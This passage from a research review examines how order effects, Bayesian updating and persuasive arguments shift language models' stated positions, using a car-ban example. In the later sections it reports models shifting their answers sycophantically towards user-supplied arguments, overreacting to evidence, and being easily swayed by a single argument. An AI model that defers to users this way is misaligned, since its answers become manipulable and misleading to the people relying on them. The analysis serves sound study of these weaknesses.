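From the first two they derive a lemma that the total attention a position receives falls steadily from the first position to the last. This is true when each token spreads its attention evenly, as in one layer of the four-token example, where the totals are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. But the proof assumes that later tokens give equal attention to any two earlier positions, and they need not. In a context of three tokens, suppose that token 2 gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to token 1, while token 3 gives 80% to token 2 and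 10% each to token 1 and itself. Token 2 then receives 1.7 in total and token 1 only 1.2. The totals also leave out residual connections, which made the last token the most influential in two of the four cases above.

The theorem establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that some reordering of some input changes the probability of some output. It does not show which positions get more weight, so a model that always favoured the last paragraph would satisfy it. It also follows almost immediately from the third assumption, because a model whose output never changed under reordering would not depend on position. Any model that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" satisfies the theorem, so the theorem does not establish how the order of two paragraphs on a car ban would affect a model's answer.

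Wu, Guo and Yiu also calculate how many runs it would take to remove the bias exactly by averaging the model's answers over every possible order. For n items this takes n! runs, which is 2 for two paragraphs but 362,880 for nine search results, as in a typical question from Naphade's dataset. Averaging over k random orders approximates the result with fewer runs. The expected error is then at most 0.5/√k, or at most 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 1 point with 2,500.

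There are also ways to make a model ignore order without averaging. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced a method that needs only one run. It gives parallel passages the same position numbers and stops the tokens of one passage from drawing on another. Later text, such as the question, can still draw on all of them. Causal masking can stay in place because no token needs to draw on later text, and word order within each passage still matters. A model can therefore meet all three assumptions and have an order effect of exactly zero between passages.

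With this method, the model cannot interpret one passage in light of another. That may be acceptable for independent search results, but not for a debate with rebuttals. *RoToR* (2025) describes PINE, an alternative in which the model interprets each passage in light of all the others and arranges them by relevance instead of by their place in the input. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the causal mask and the ordinary position encoding with versions that treat the passages as an unordered set. Both methods give up ordinary causal masking, and Wu, Guo and Yiu accept that doing so avoids their result.

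Their experiments support primacy better than the theorems do. They put an irrelevant number in one of eight places in a short text and asked twelve models for a numerical estimate. On average, the number shifted the estimate more when it came earlier. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and an average over twelve models doesn't show that every model must behave this way.

### From influence on a token to influence on an opinion

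The influence curves show how strongly each part of the text affects the model's next token, but not in which direction. A paragraph against the car ban may have great influence because it moves the model's position against the ban or because its argument is weak and moves the model towards the ban. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged their curves over ordinary web text and left the link to task performance for future work. Chowdhury likewise does not claim that his measure of influence predicts whether a model will retrieve a fact.

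Behaviour varies too much for a fixed curve to explain it. The reversal that Hämäläinen found in GPT-4o happened without any change to the model's weights. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 under conditions that differed in wording. It consistently found primacy, but the effect was about five times as large in one condition as in another.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reported pronounced position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but almost none in models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. An answer that follows such reasoning can draw on what the model has just written, and the influence curves for a single next token do not cover this case.

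A more direct test is to change part of the mechanism and see whether the answers change. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, did this with two older models that classified sentences after reading a few labelled examples. The models tended to favour the labels of the latest examples. Yu and Ananiadou identified the twelve attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) that mattered most for the answer in each model. Removing the effect of position encoding from those heads reduced the recency bias by 17%, so position encoding does affect the answers, but most of the bias remained. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that position encoding in earlier layers accounts for part of the rest, because it has already shifted the last token's vector towards nearby examples before these heads use that vector.

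## When should order matter, and how much contrary text should overturn a position?

An order effect is an error when the order carries no information about the question. Two independent air-quality studies should support the same conclusion whichever one a model reads first, but a correction should replace the figure it corrects. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, formalizes this distinction. It also implies that contrary text should overturn a position once its evidence outweighs the model's initial leaning, regardless of the text's length.

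### Evidence multiplies odds

To apply the rule to the car ban, we need a claim that could be true or false, such as "the ban would do more good than harm". Call it H. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. When a piece of evidence E arrives,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × p(E | H) / p(E | not H)

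The last fraction is the Bayes factor. Suppose another city banned cars and hospital admissions fell. If that is twice as likely when H is true as when H is false, reading about it should double the odds. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again:

odds after both = odds before × factor for E₁ × factor for E₂

This form requires the two pieces to be independent once we know whether H is true. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use the same rule to judge models that read experimental results one at a time. The order of independent evidence does not matter, because a product is the same in any order.

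The order of evidence should not affect the final position even when the evidence overlaps, although it does affect how much each piece adds. If a newspaper article merely repeats a study, whichever of the two comes second should add almost nothing, because otherwise the same finding is counted twice. Models seem to make this mistake. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) notes Naphade's finding that paraphrases can outweigh distinct support.

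Formally, observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same probability:

p(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = p(the same observations in any other order)

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a trial in which 50 patients take a new headache drug and 50 take ibuprofen. The trial is designed so that the order of patients in the records doesn't matter. Observations whose order doesn't matter are called exchangeable, and they need not be independent. For example, each card dealt from a shuffled deck changes the odds for the next card, but every order of the same cards is equally likely.

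### The car ban in bits

Adding is easier than multiplying, so we take the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit is a bit, and each bit doubles or halves the odds, depending on its sign. Zero bits means a probability of 50%, +1 means 67%, and +2 means 80%.

Suppose a model starts with a slight lean of +0.5 towards the ban. It then reads an argument in favour worth +2 and one against worth −2. If the model has a recency bias, it might give the earlier argument only half its proper weight.

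| Weighting and order | Log-odds | Support for the ban |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal weights, either order | 0.5 + 2 − 2 = +0.5 | 59% |
| Earlier argument counts half: for, then against | 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5 | 41% |
| Earlier argument counts half: against, then for | 0.5 − 2/2 + 2 = +1.5 | 74% |

If the arguments count equally, they cancel, and the model should end where it started. With the recency bias, it opposes the ban in one order and clearly supports it in the other. A model that gave the later argument half weight would be just as wrong, because it would produce the same two numbers with the orders swapped.

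The same sums show how much contrary text should overturn a position. A model at +0.5 bits should change sides after more than half a bit of net evidence against the ban. A model at +4 bits, or 94%, should need more than 4 bits, so two independent arguments of 2 bits each would bring it only to 50%.

The number of arguments matters much less than their weight. A determined opponent can produce ten arguments against almost any policy, good or bad, so the existence of ten arguments is almost no evidence that a policy is bad (its Bayes factor is close to 1). The arguments should move the model only if they are better than one would expect from an opponent of a good policy.

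### When the order is part of the evidence

Suppose a council report says the ban cut pollution by 30%, and a later notice corrects the figure to 3%. The model should use the corrected figure. If both documents are dated, it can tell which is current, so their order in the context should not change its answer. If they are undated, their order may be the only clue to which came later. The same applies when a newer report updates an older one. A model that always trusted the text nearest the question would handle corrections well in a chronological file but badly in search results, which may not be in date order.

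In a conversation, order is often the only way to tell which instruction applies. If a user says "Ask me before booking anything" and later says "You don't need to ask anymore", the model may book without asking, but if the user says these in the reverse order, it must ask first. A model that gave both instructions equal weight would misunderstand the user.

It is harder to say whether order should matter when one argument answers another. Suppose the ban's opponents say that shops depend on deliveries, and its supporters reply that vans could still come before ten in the morning. The reply may be puzzling if it comes first, but once both arguments are in the context, their contents support the same conclusion in either order. The order of a real debate also shows who had a chance to respond. If the opponents could have answered the reply but didn't, their silence is some evidence that it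 is sound. Their silence is not evidence if the debate ended before they could answer, so a judge should be wary of closing arguments such as the second debater's last turn in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) removed information about order by renumbering the positions in a list of examples, so that Qwen2.5-7B treated each example as starting from the same place. In a task where order was irrelevant, predicting the next symbol in a random sequence, this cut the variance between orderings by a factor of about 21 but made the predictions slightly less accurate. In another task, where the right answer depended on which example came first, it lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 88% to 52%. Making a model ignore order can therefore do far more harm than the order effect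 it removes.

Medical records are a practical case where a model should take account of time. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used intensive-care records to test whether models revise their estimates well as a patient's condition changes. Adding a preceding judgment to the context changed some estimates, and those changes worsened the prediction more often than they improved it.

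Zeng and Zhang also kept the current evidence fixed and raised the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90%, which shifted the models' new estimates by 26.2 percentage points. Bayes' rule could justify a shift of up to 80 points if the earlier estimate summarised information missing from the current evidence, but no shift if the current evidence had fully superseded it. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't show that the models relied too much on the earlier estimate. The increase in errors, however, suggests that they often failed to distinguish these cases.

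### Do models give evidence the right weight?

Recent models can do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule if they reason in writing first. Filbry and colleagues invented fictional proteins and gave models the probabilities needed to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to. Without reasoning, the models' answers strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer on the simpler problems, and their remaining mistakes were mostly numerical. On problems too hard to solve exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly until the researchers let it run code.

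Arguments about a car ban don't come with probabilities, so a model has to judge how much weight to give them. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using biological hypotheses for which they already had a direct experimental result. The models read up to 16 related results and gave a probability for the hypothesis after each one. The researchers then compared the size of each change in probability with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported.

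All the models overreacted on average, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the overreaction of one model that the researchers had trained on the task could have been due to chance. The largest overreaction came from Qwen3, an open model, when it answered without reasoning. Its changes in log-odds were about eight times too large, so when its stated odds rose tenfold, the actual odds of the hypothesis rose by a factor of only about 1.35.

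Overreaction of this size can overturn a well-supported position. Suppose a model starts with 94% confidence (+4 bits) and reads contrary evidence worth one bit. Its confidence should fall to 89%, but if it moves by nearly eight bits instead, it falls to about 7%. A model could overreact this much and still reach the same position whatever the order of the evidence.

Igoe and colleagues also rearranged the evidence and found primacy in models based on Qwen3. The largest bias among the models they had trained was about a third of a bit, and written reasoning reduced the bias by about a sixth of a bit. They found a larger problem when they paired a supporting result with a matching opposing one. If the results are independent, the weight of the pair should equal the sum of the separate weights, but for Qwen3 without reasoning, the two differed by about 2.5 bits, which is more than the weight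 of either argument in the car-ban example. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because experiments on related drugs and genes are not fully independent. Still, correcting these models for order would leave most of their error.

### The martingale test

Reordering the data is the obvious way to test whether a model treats it as exchangeable. Falck and colleagues instead based their test on the fact that a model cannot learn anything about the world from data it made up.

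Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four flips. A simple Bayesian forecaster that began with every possible bias equally likely now gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. If it imagines that the fifth flip is heads, its forecast for the sixth rises to 5/7. If it imagines tails, the forecast falls to 4/7. It should imagine heads two times in three, so its average forecast is

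2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

The imagined flip leaves the forecast unchanged on average. This is the martingale property, which in general requires that

p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

Suppose a forecaster gives heads a 65% chance, but would move to 80% after imagining heads and 60% after imagining tails. Weighted by its original forecast, these average 73%, so it has become more confident in heads without seeing another flip. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that fails this test is not treating the data as exchangeable, though one that passes might still depend on order in some other way.

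The researchers gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a series of observations, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian forecaster. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures became common when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

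The failures on long runs count less against the models than the other failures do, because a model that errs on 1% of its steps has a 22% chance of at least one mistake in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short runs. All these models are also several generations old, and the researchers tested them without written reasoning. Newer evidence still points to a dependence on order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a language model estimating an unknown function from a few points could reach different final estimates when the same points arrived in different orders, while a standard statistical method reached the same result each time.

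Researchers have extended the martingale idea from coin flips to opinions and to a model's own successive answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses it to check whether those answers drift, without assuming that any data are exchangeable. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's view before and after reasoning. If a model is 70% in favour of the car ban, we should not be able to predict from that figure alone whether reasoning will raise or lower it. If models that lean towards a claim reliably lean further after reasoning, their starting view is driving the change, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. This is the opposite of giving way too easily, and reordering the evidence would not necessarily reveal it.

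### Right on average and wrong in each order

Chlon and colleagues accept that models fail tests of exchangeability but argue that a failure can cost very little. They measure the cost by log loss, which penalises a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For each question, they compare the model's expected penalty with that of a Bayesian forecaster and call the difference regret. They then prove that

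average regret over orders = regret of the averaged forecast + cost of using one order

The last term is never negative. It is zero only if every order gives the same forecast.

The car-ban example shows how the two parts can differ. Treat 59% as the correct probability. The forecasts of 41% and 74% average to 57.7%, and the regret divides as follows:

0.0826 bits = 0.0003 bits + 0.0823 bits

The forecast averaged over orderings is almost perfect, and nearly all the regret comes from reading the arguments in a single order. In this sense, a model can be Bayesian on average but not for a given order.

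Chlon and colleagues measured regret directly on tasks with a known correct probability. After 256 random binary symbols in a single order, regret was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. For more realistic tasks, they measured how much averaging over orders improved the probability of the right answer.

| What changes order | Model | Typical relative gain from averaging |
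|---|---|---:|
| Eight worked examples before an exam question | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% |
| Passages of evidence for a factual question | Llama-3.1-8B | 1% per token |
| Passages of evidence for a factual question | Qwen2.5-7B | 11% per token |

Using an arbitrary order of worked examples hurt performance almost not at all. Of the 359 exam questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order tested. Using an arbitrary order of evidence hurt performance more, and much more for one model than for the other. These effects are averages over many questions, so order can still decide the answer to a few questions even when the average effect is small.

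The reply and the martingale test are compatible, and which one matters depends on how someone uses the model. A forecaster who makes thousands of predictions may accept a small average regret. Someone who asks once about the car ban gets 41% or 74%, and it helps them little that the average is about right. Averaging over orders is a practical remedy, discussed later, but Chlon and colleagues warn against it where order carries meaning. It also fails to correct some errors. It works in the car-ban example because the two arguments are equally strong. If they were worth +3 and −2 and the model halved the earlier one, averaging the log-odds over both orders would give +1.25 instead of the correct +1.5.

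### When repeated examples tip the answer

A model that gives each item equal weight can still seem to ignore a long run of text and then change its answer quickly, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. A step that raises an answer's probability from 27% to 50% would raise a probability of 2% only to 5%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such an S-curve in Llama-3.1-8B. They filled the context with up to 128 examples of an assistant agreeing or disagreeing with statements as a particular character would, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the character. In the formula they fitted to the results, the log-odds (now in natural logarithms) after N examples are

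b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the lean before any examples, γ is the strength of the examples, and α sets how quickly additional ones lose force. The answer tips when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, halving the initial lean from b = −4 to b = −2 cuts the number of examples needed to change the model's position by three quarters, from 16 to 4.

| Examples | Probability with b = −4 | Probability with b = −2 |
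|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

If every example counted fully (α = 0), a model with b = −4 would tip after only four examples. It is reasonable for later examples to count somewhat less when they overlap with earlier ones, since a fifteenth psychopathic answer adds little to the first fourteen. The fitted formula describes how quickly the model discounts repetition, but not whether it discounts by the right amount.

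Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the curve by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal calculation, as if they had changed b. The formula's predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.98 on average, and its predicted tipping points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. But they fitted the formula to average behaviour, so it is less informative about a single conversation.

An S-curve also doesn't prove that a model is weighing hypotheses. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) adapted the formula to a task in which Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next word in a walk around a hidden network of words. By changing the model's internal state, they found evidence that it both inferred the network's overall shape and copied word pairs it had recently seen. Copying could produce part of the change in its answers without the model judging which network was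 more likely.

Applying the formula to arguments is an extrapolation. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, N counts in-context examples, sample questions and answers placed before the real question. These examples all point the same way, and they show how the assistant should answer without giving reasons to believe anything. Arguments about the car ban differ in strength, repeat one another and come from both sides. To predict how many opposing paragraphs would overturn a model's support, a researcher would have to refit b, γ and α on paragraphs, and the formula would still not account for their order.

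## How far does a stated position move as a conversation or a reading grows?

A ten-round conversation or a single book can change a model's stated position substantially. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions, and that Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on policy after reading political texts. Both figures include some changes that would have happened by chance. Experiments with better baselines also find large shifts on some questions, and almost none on others.

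Researchers have mostly measured this movement directly, without trying to predict it from a formula such as the S-curve in the previous section.

### Ask, add text, ask again

Geng and colleagues recorded a model's answer, let text build up in its context, and asked the same question again.

The conversations used 60 moral dilemmas chosen from 600 written by models, half for commercial models and half for open ones. In one, street artists plan a loud performance in a public square while two of their permits are stuck in a backlog, and the model has to say whether the city should let them go ahead. A second set of questions concerned requests that an assistant might refuse on safety grounds. The model then discussed its answer for up to ten rounds with another assistant that took the opposite view. In the debate version, both could argue as they liked. In the persuasion version, the other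 assistant had to rely on one technique, such as presenting facts, telling stories that invite empathy, or citing people of high status.

The reading tasks used seven conservative and seven progressive texts, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. The model read a text, summarised the parts that captured its spirit, and then answered questions on 51 policies, such as gun control and rent control. In a research version, it searched the web for material about the text instead.

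The researchers also tested behaviour. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. Another model, acting as judge, counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But an officer who favoured looser controls might also deny that applicant, so actions like this are weak evidence of an opinion.

### What ten rounds of argument did

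The table shows how often two of the models changed their stated position.

| Conversation | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open debate | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 27.2% |

Appeals to empathy changed 65.7% of GPT-5's answers. Stated positions moved mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour changed later, so a short test could miss a change in behaviour. The choice of persuasion technique made little difference to behaviour. When the persuader cited high-status people, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour in 43.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 41.1%, although GPT-5 had changed its stated answers far more often.

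Claude Sonnet 4 may have faced less pressure, so the gap between the two models in the table doesn't necessarily mean that it is harder to persuade. Claude often refused the safety questions, and Geng and colleagues think these refusals tended to convince the other assistant that the request was harmful.

Chance could also account for some of the changes. The model had to support or oppose each proposal, with no neutral option, and the researchers had asked for dilemmas without an obviously correct answer. A model whose leaning never changes can still give different answers on two occasions, as the car-ban example in the first section showed. With only two options, this happens at most half the time on average. Both of GPT-5's figures in the table are above that limit, but on 30 dilemmas a share near 55% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Repeated asking alone could therefore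 explain the 54.7% figure, but the 72.7% figure is too high for that.

The reported shifts don't subtract the changes that would appear if the researchers simply asked again, or asked after ten rounds about something else.

### Books and web research

Research serves as a partial control for the reading results, because it exposed the models to the same subjects in much less detail. The research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions. Across all the models tested, research changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of stated positions on average. The averages in the table are calculated from the results for individual texts.

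| Model | After conservative texts | After progressive texts | After research on the same texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 20% | 11% |

GPT-5 changed only about one answer in 51 after research. Chance variation would have affected those answers too, so it can explain very little of the model's 15% shift after conservative texts. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the progressive texts had about the same effect as research, and their answers might have changed as often with nothing added. Conservative texts clearly moved Claude's answers further.

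Conservative texts probably had more effect because the models started with mostly progressive answers. GPT-5 gave the conservative answer on only about a fifth of the topics, so a progressive book could change few of its answers. Longer conservative readings also shifted the models' answers further.

The results for behaviour look noisier. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its action in about 30% of tasks after conservative texts, 26% after progressive ones and 24% after research. A model that acted differently on about a quarter of the tasks each time, whatever it had read, would produce nearly the same figures. Grok 4 changed its action in 48% of tasks after conservative texts and 17% after progressive ones, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

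Geng's account of the work, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), argues that statistical tests show the shifts are systematic. But the tests in the paper's appendix only check whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero, and any model that sometimes answers at random would pass. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random switches towards each side should balance out on average if a model's leaning has not changed. After the progressive texts, Grok 4 changed 20% of its answers, and most of those changes were towards progressive positions, for a net movement of about 15 percentage points.

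### Persuasion or a borrowed point of view?

Reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* changed Grok 4's answer on 24 of the 51 topics. Grok initially gave the conservative answer on about 41% of the topics, so if all the changes were in that direction, the share rose to about 88%. The survey included questions about banning TikTok and requiring insurers to cover fertility treatment, and a book first published in 1953 can hardly contain specific arguments about either. Grok may have answered as it predicted a conservative would, much like the simulated partisans in a later section.

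Geng and colleagues removed the sentences closest in meaning to each topic, which they identified by comparing numerical representations of the sentences and topics. They used ten topics and three texts from each side. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4's stated positions shifted in 90% of cases. When 10 to 200 sentences were removed, they still shifted in 83% to 90% of cases. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information about a topic.

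The reverse test complicates this conclusion, because Grok's position still shifted in 77% of cases when it read only the ten closest sentences instead of the book. With 50 sentences, the figure was back to 90%. A few relevant sentences were therefore nearly enough to produce the shift, even though the position also shifted when Grok read the rest of the book without them. The book may repeat its outlook so often that removing 200 sentences leaves plenty of others that convey it. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, 200 sentences are only about 6% of an 80,000-token text.

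The model's own summary is another possible cause. The researchers had just had the model write a passage capturing the spirit of the book, and this passage was closer to the question than the book was. A model with a recency bias would give it extra weight. Asking the questions without a summary, or placing the summary before the book, would help to separate the summary's effect from the book's.

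Newer models have since replaced all the ones in this study, and no one appears to have repeated it on the models of 2026. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) proposes a benchmark for tracking a model's beliefs as evidence builds up over several turns, which could help compare newer models with older ones. How newer models would behave is also unclear. The AIhub article reports that more capable models often shift more, but *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* (2026) found that larger models tended to follow the context less. That study tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion weights on short expressions of belief about factual matters, so its results may not apply to commercial models reading political books.

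### One-sided and balanced arguments

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used short arguments, which are easier to control than books. They took 107 disputed issues, some political and some not (such as whether golf is a sport), and about a thousand human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They reworded the questions to be neutral and asked each one in six versions, 15 times per version. The versions included no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority for one side, or equal numbers on each side. The researchers shuffled the arguments each time.

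This design deals with two weaknesses of the before-and-after comparison. Ninety answers per condition give a fair estimate of the model's leaning because chance changes mostly cancel out, and shuffling stops one side from always having the better place in the order.

Models usually moved towards the side with more arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. When given only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and when given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. With a three-to-one majority of arguments for removal, it supported removal 93.3% of the time, but with the same majority against, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time.

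A single argument sometimes had a disproportionate effect. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, when given only arguments against the law. When one argument in favour was added, it took a negative view only 6.7% of the time. In the terms of the previous section, that argument would have to count for more than eight bits, or odds of more than 250 to 1, and no ordinary policy argument is that strong. The model may instead have treated the one opposing argument as a cue about what kind of answer was wanted. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

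Triedman and Shmatikov call this movement open-mindedness and combine it into a score:

score on an issue = 100 × (sum of weight × shift, counting only the conditions where the majority answer flips) / 9

The score gives balanced arguments a weight of 3, each three-to-one condition 2, and each one-sided condition 1. On the ten issues that divided the models most, Grok 3 had the highest score, 10.6 out of 100, which was 39% above the median. A high score is almost impossible, so 10.6 is larger than it looks. Suppose a model always supports the car ban without arguments, switches completely whenever most of the arguments oppose it, and keeps its view when they are balanced. It flips in one of the one-sided conditions and one of the three-to-one conditions, so it scores 33. A model that drops from 95% support to 55% scores 0 because its majority answer stays the same.

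The score also doesn't rise consistently with model size. Grok 3 scored almost twice as high as Grok 3 mini, but GPT-4o mini scored higher than GPT-4o.

Some answers changed for reasons other than persuasion. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of the runs without arguments, but stopped refusing when the context contained any arguments, even balanced ones. A few models moved in the opposite direction from the arguments they read. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against a ban.

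### Positions that stayed put

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026), most positions that started out negative or neutral did not become positive when the models were given arguments for the positive side. The study used 30 historical, political and religious questions, each with three to seven plain one-sentence arguments. Five open models gave 50 answers per question, and the majority answer counted as the model's position.

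The wording of the task made a large difference. The following table shows the share of all questions on which a model's position became positive after it read the arguments in a single block.

| Model | Asked directly for yes or no | Asked directly to agree or disagree | Asked to confirm the view with yes or no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 37% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 43% | 0% |
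| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 13% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 53% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The zeros don't show that the models held firm convictions, because the models stayed almost entirely neutral, with or without arguments, when asked to confirm a view with yes or no. Majority voting also hides smaller shifts, since the recorded position stays the same if positive answers rise from 5 out of 50 to 24. Geng and colleagues used single answers, which can instead record a change when there was no shift.

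Cisneros-Velarde also ran a control that the reading study lacked, replacing each question's arguments with those for another question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the original arguments raised the share of "I agree" positions from 3% to 47%. With the replacements, the share was 3% or lower. Neither unrelated text nor asking again produced the shift, so the content of the arguments mattered, at least in this condition.

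In another version, the researcher supplied replies in which the model appeared to agree with each argument in turn. This generally worked better than a block of text when the final question asked the model to agree or disagree. An application that stores a conversation could produce the same effect by accident, because the model's earlier concessions stay in the context and make another one more likely.

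### Arguments from the user

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, interprets similar movement as sycophancy. Four models rated their agreement with 62 political propositions on a scale from −2 to 2, with and without an argument written by GPT-4. Across models and conditions, the average shift ranged from 0.48 to 1.44 points. Each rating averaged ten runs with different wordings, which reduces noise, but the shifts are absolute differences, so any remaining noise can only make them larger.

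All four models shifted their position further when the argument against the proposition came after they had stated a view than when it came with the question. For Llama-3.2, the average shift rose from 0.48 to 1.44 points. An argument that follows the model's first answer looks like a reply from the user, and it is also closer to the new answer, so the increase could reflect deference, recency or both.

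How easily the models' positions shifted depended on the subject. Their positions were stable on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but shifted easily on whether charity is better than social security for helping disadvantaged people. Training may have fixed answers of the first kind more firmly. The experiment does not separate the effect of the user's apparent opinion from that of the quality of the argument, so sycophancy is only one possible explanation of the results. Persuasive arguments could have shifted the positions in the same direction.

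### Does the movement level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that models did not drift steadily further with each turn of a conversation. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers in simulated shops and airlines, each with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. The researchers compared the tested models with GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal.

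Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q is the tested model's probability for each possible next token, and p is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. In the customer task, it stayed within a fairly narrow range from the early turns to the late ones.

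Dongre and colleagues explain this as an equilibrium. Imperfect memory pushes the model away from its goal, and the parts of the context that still state the goal pull it back. They fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

D at the next turn − D now = a + b × D now

If b is negative, the divergence D tends to fall when it is above the equilibrium −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

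The negative slope is weak evidence of a force pulling the model back. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be exactly −1. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, so two of the three are almost what chance alone would give. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns. The data support the claim that divergence didn't climb steadily over a short conversation, but they are little guide to what happens over hundreds of turns.

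Reminders of the goal look useful on balance, though they don't work every time. In the customer task, restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. The customers' average scores for keeping to their goals and profiles, as judged by a separate model, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it slightly for the 70-billion-parameter version, from 14.8 to 15.7.

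The divergence measures how much the tested model's answers differ from GPT-4.1's, not whether either model has changed its position. Suppose both models support the car ban with a probability of 80%, and an argument moves both to 20%. The divergence is zero before and after, although both have changed sides. If only GPT-4.1 moves, the divergence on this yes-or-no answer rises from zero to 1.2 bits, even though the tested model's position hasn't changed. On longer answers, the divergence also reflects differences in wording and style.

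The finding is therefore compatible with the large shifts in Geng and colleagues' conversations. The models' stated positions there also moved early and then changed little, but they settled at a new position instead of returning to the old one. A goal reminder also has no exact equivalent for opinions. Telling a model that it used to support the car ban adds more text in favour of the ban, and whether that text should influence the model depends on why it held that view.

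### Is moving with arguments a fault?

Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say whether an open-minded model is better. They point out that users tend to approve when a model moves towards arguments they agree with and object when it moves the other way. They also say their score measures how easily someone could manipulate the model, since the behaviour that lets it learn from good sources also lets bad ones mislead it.

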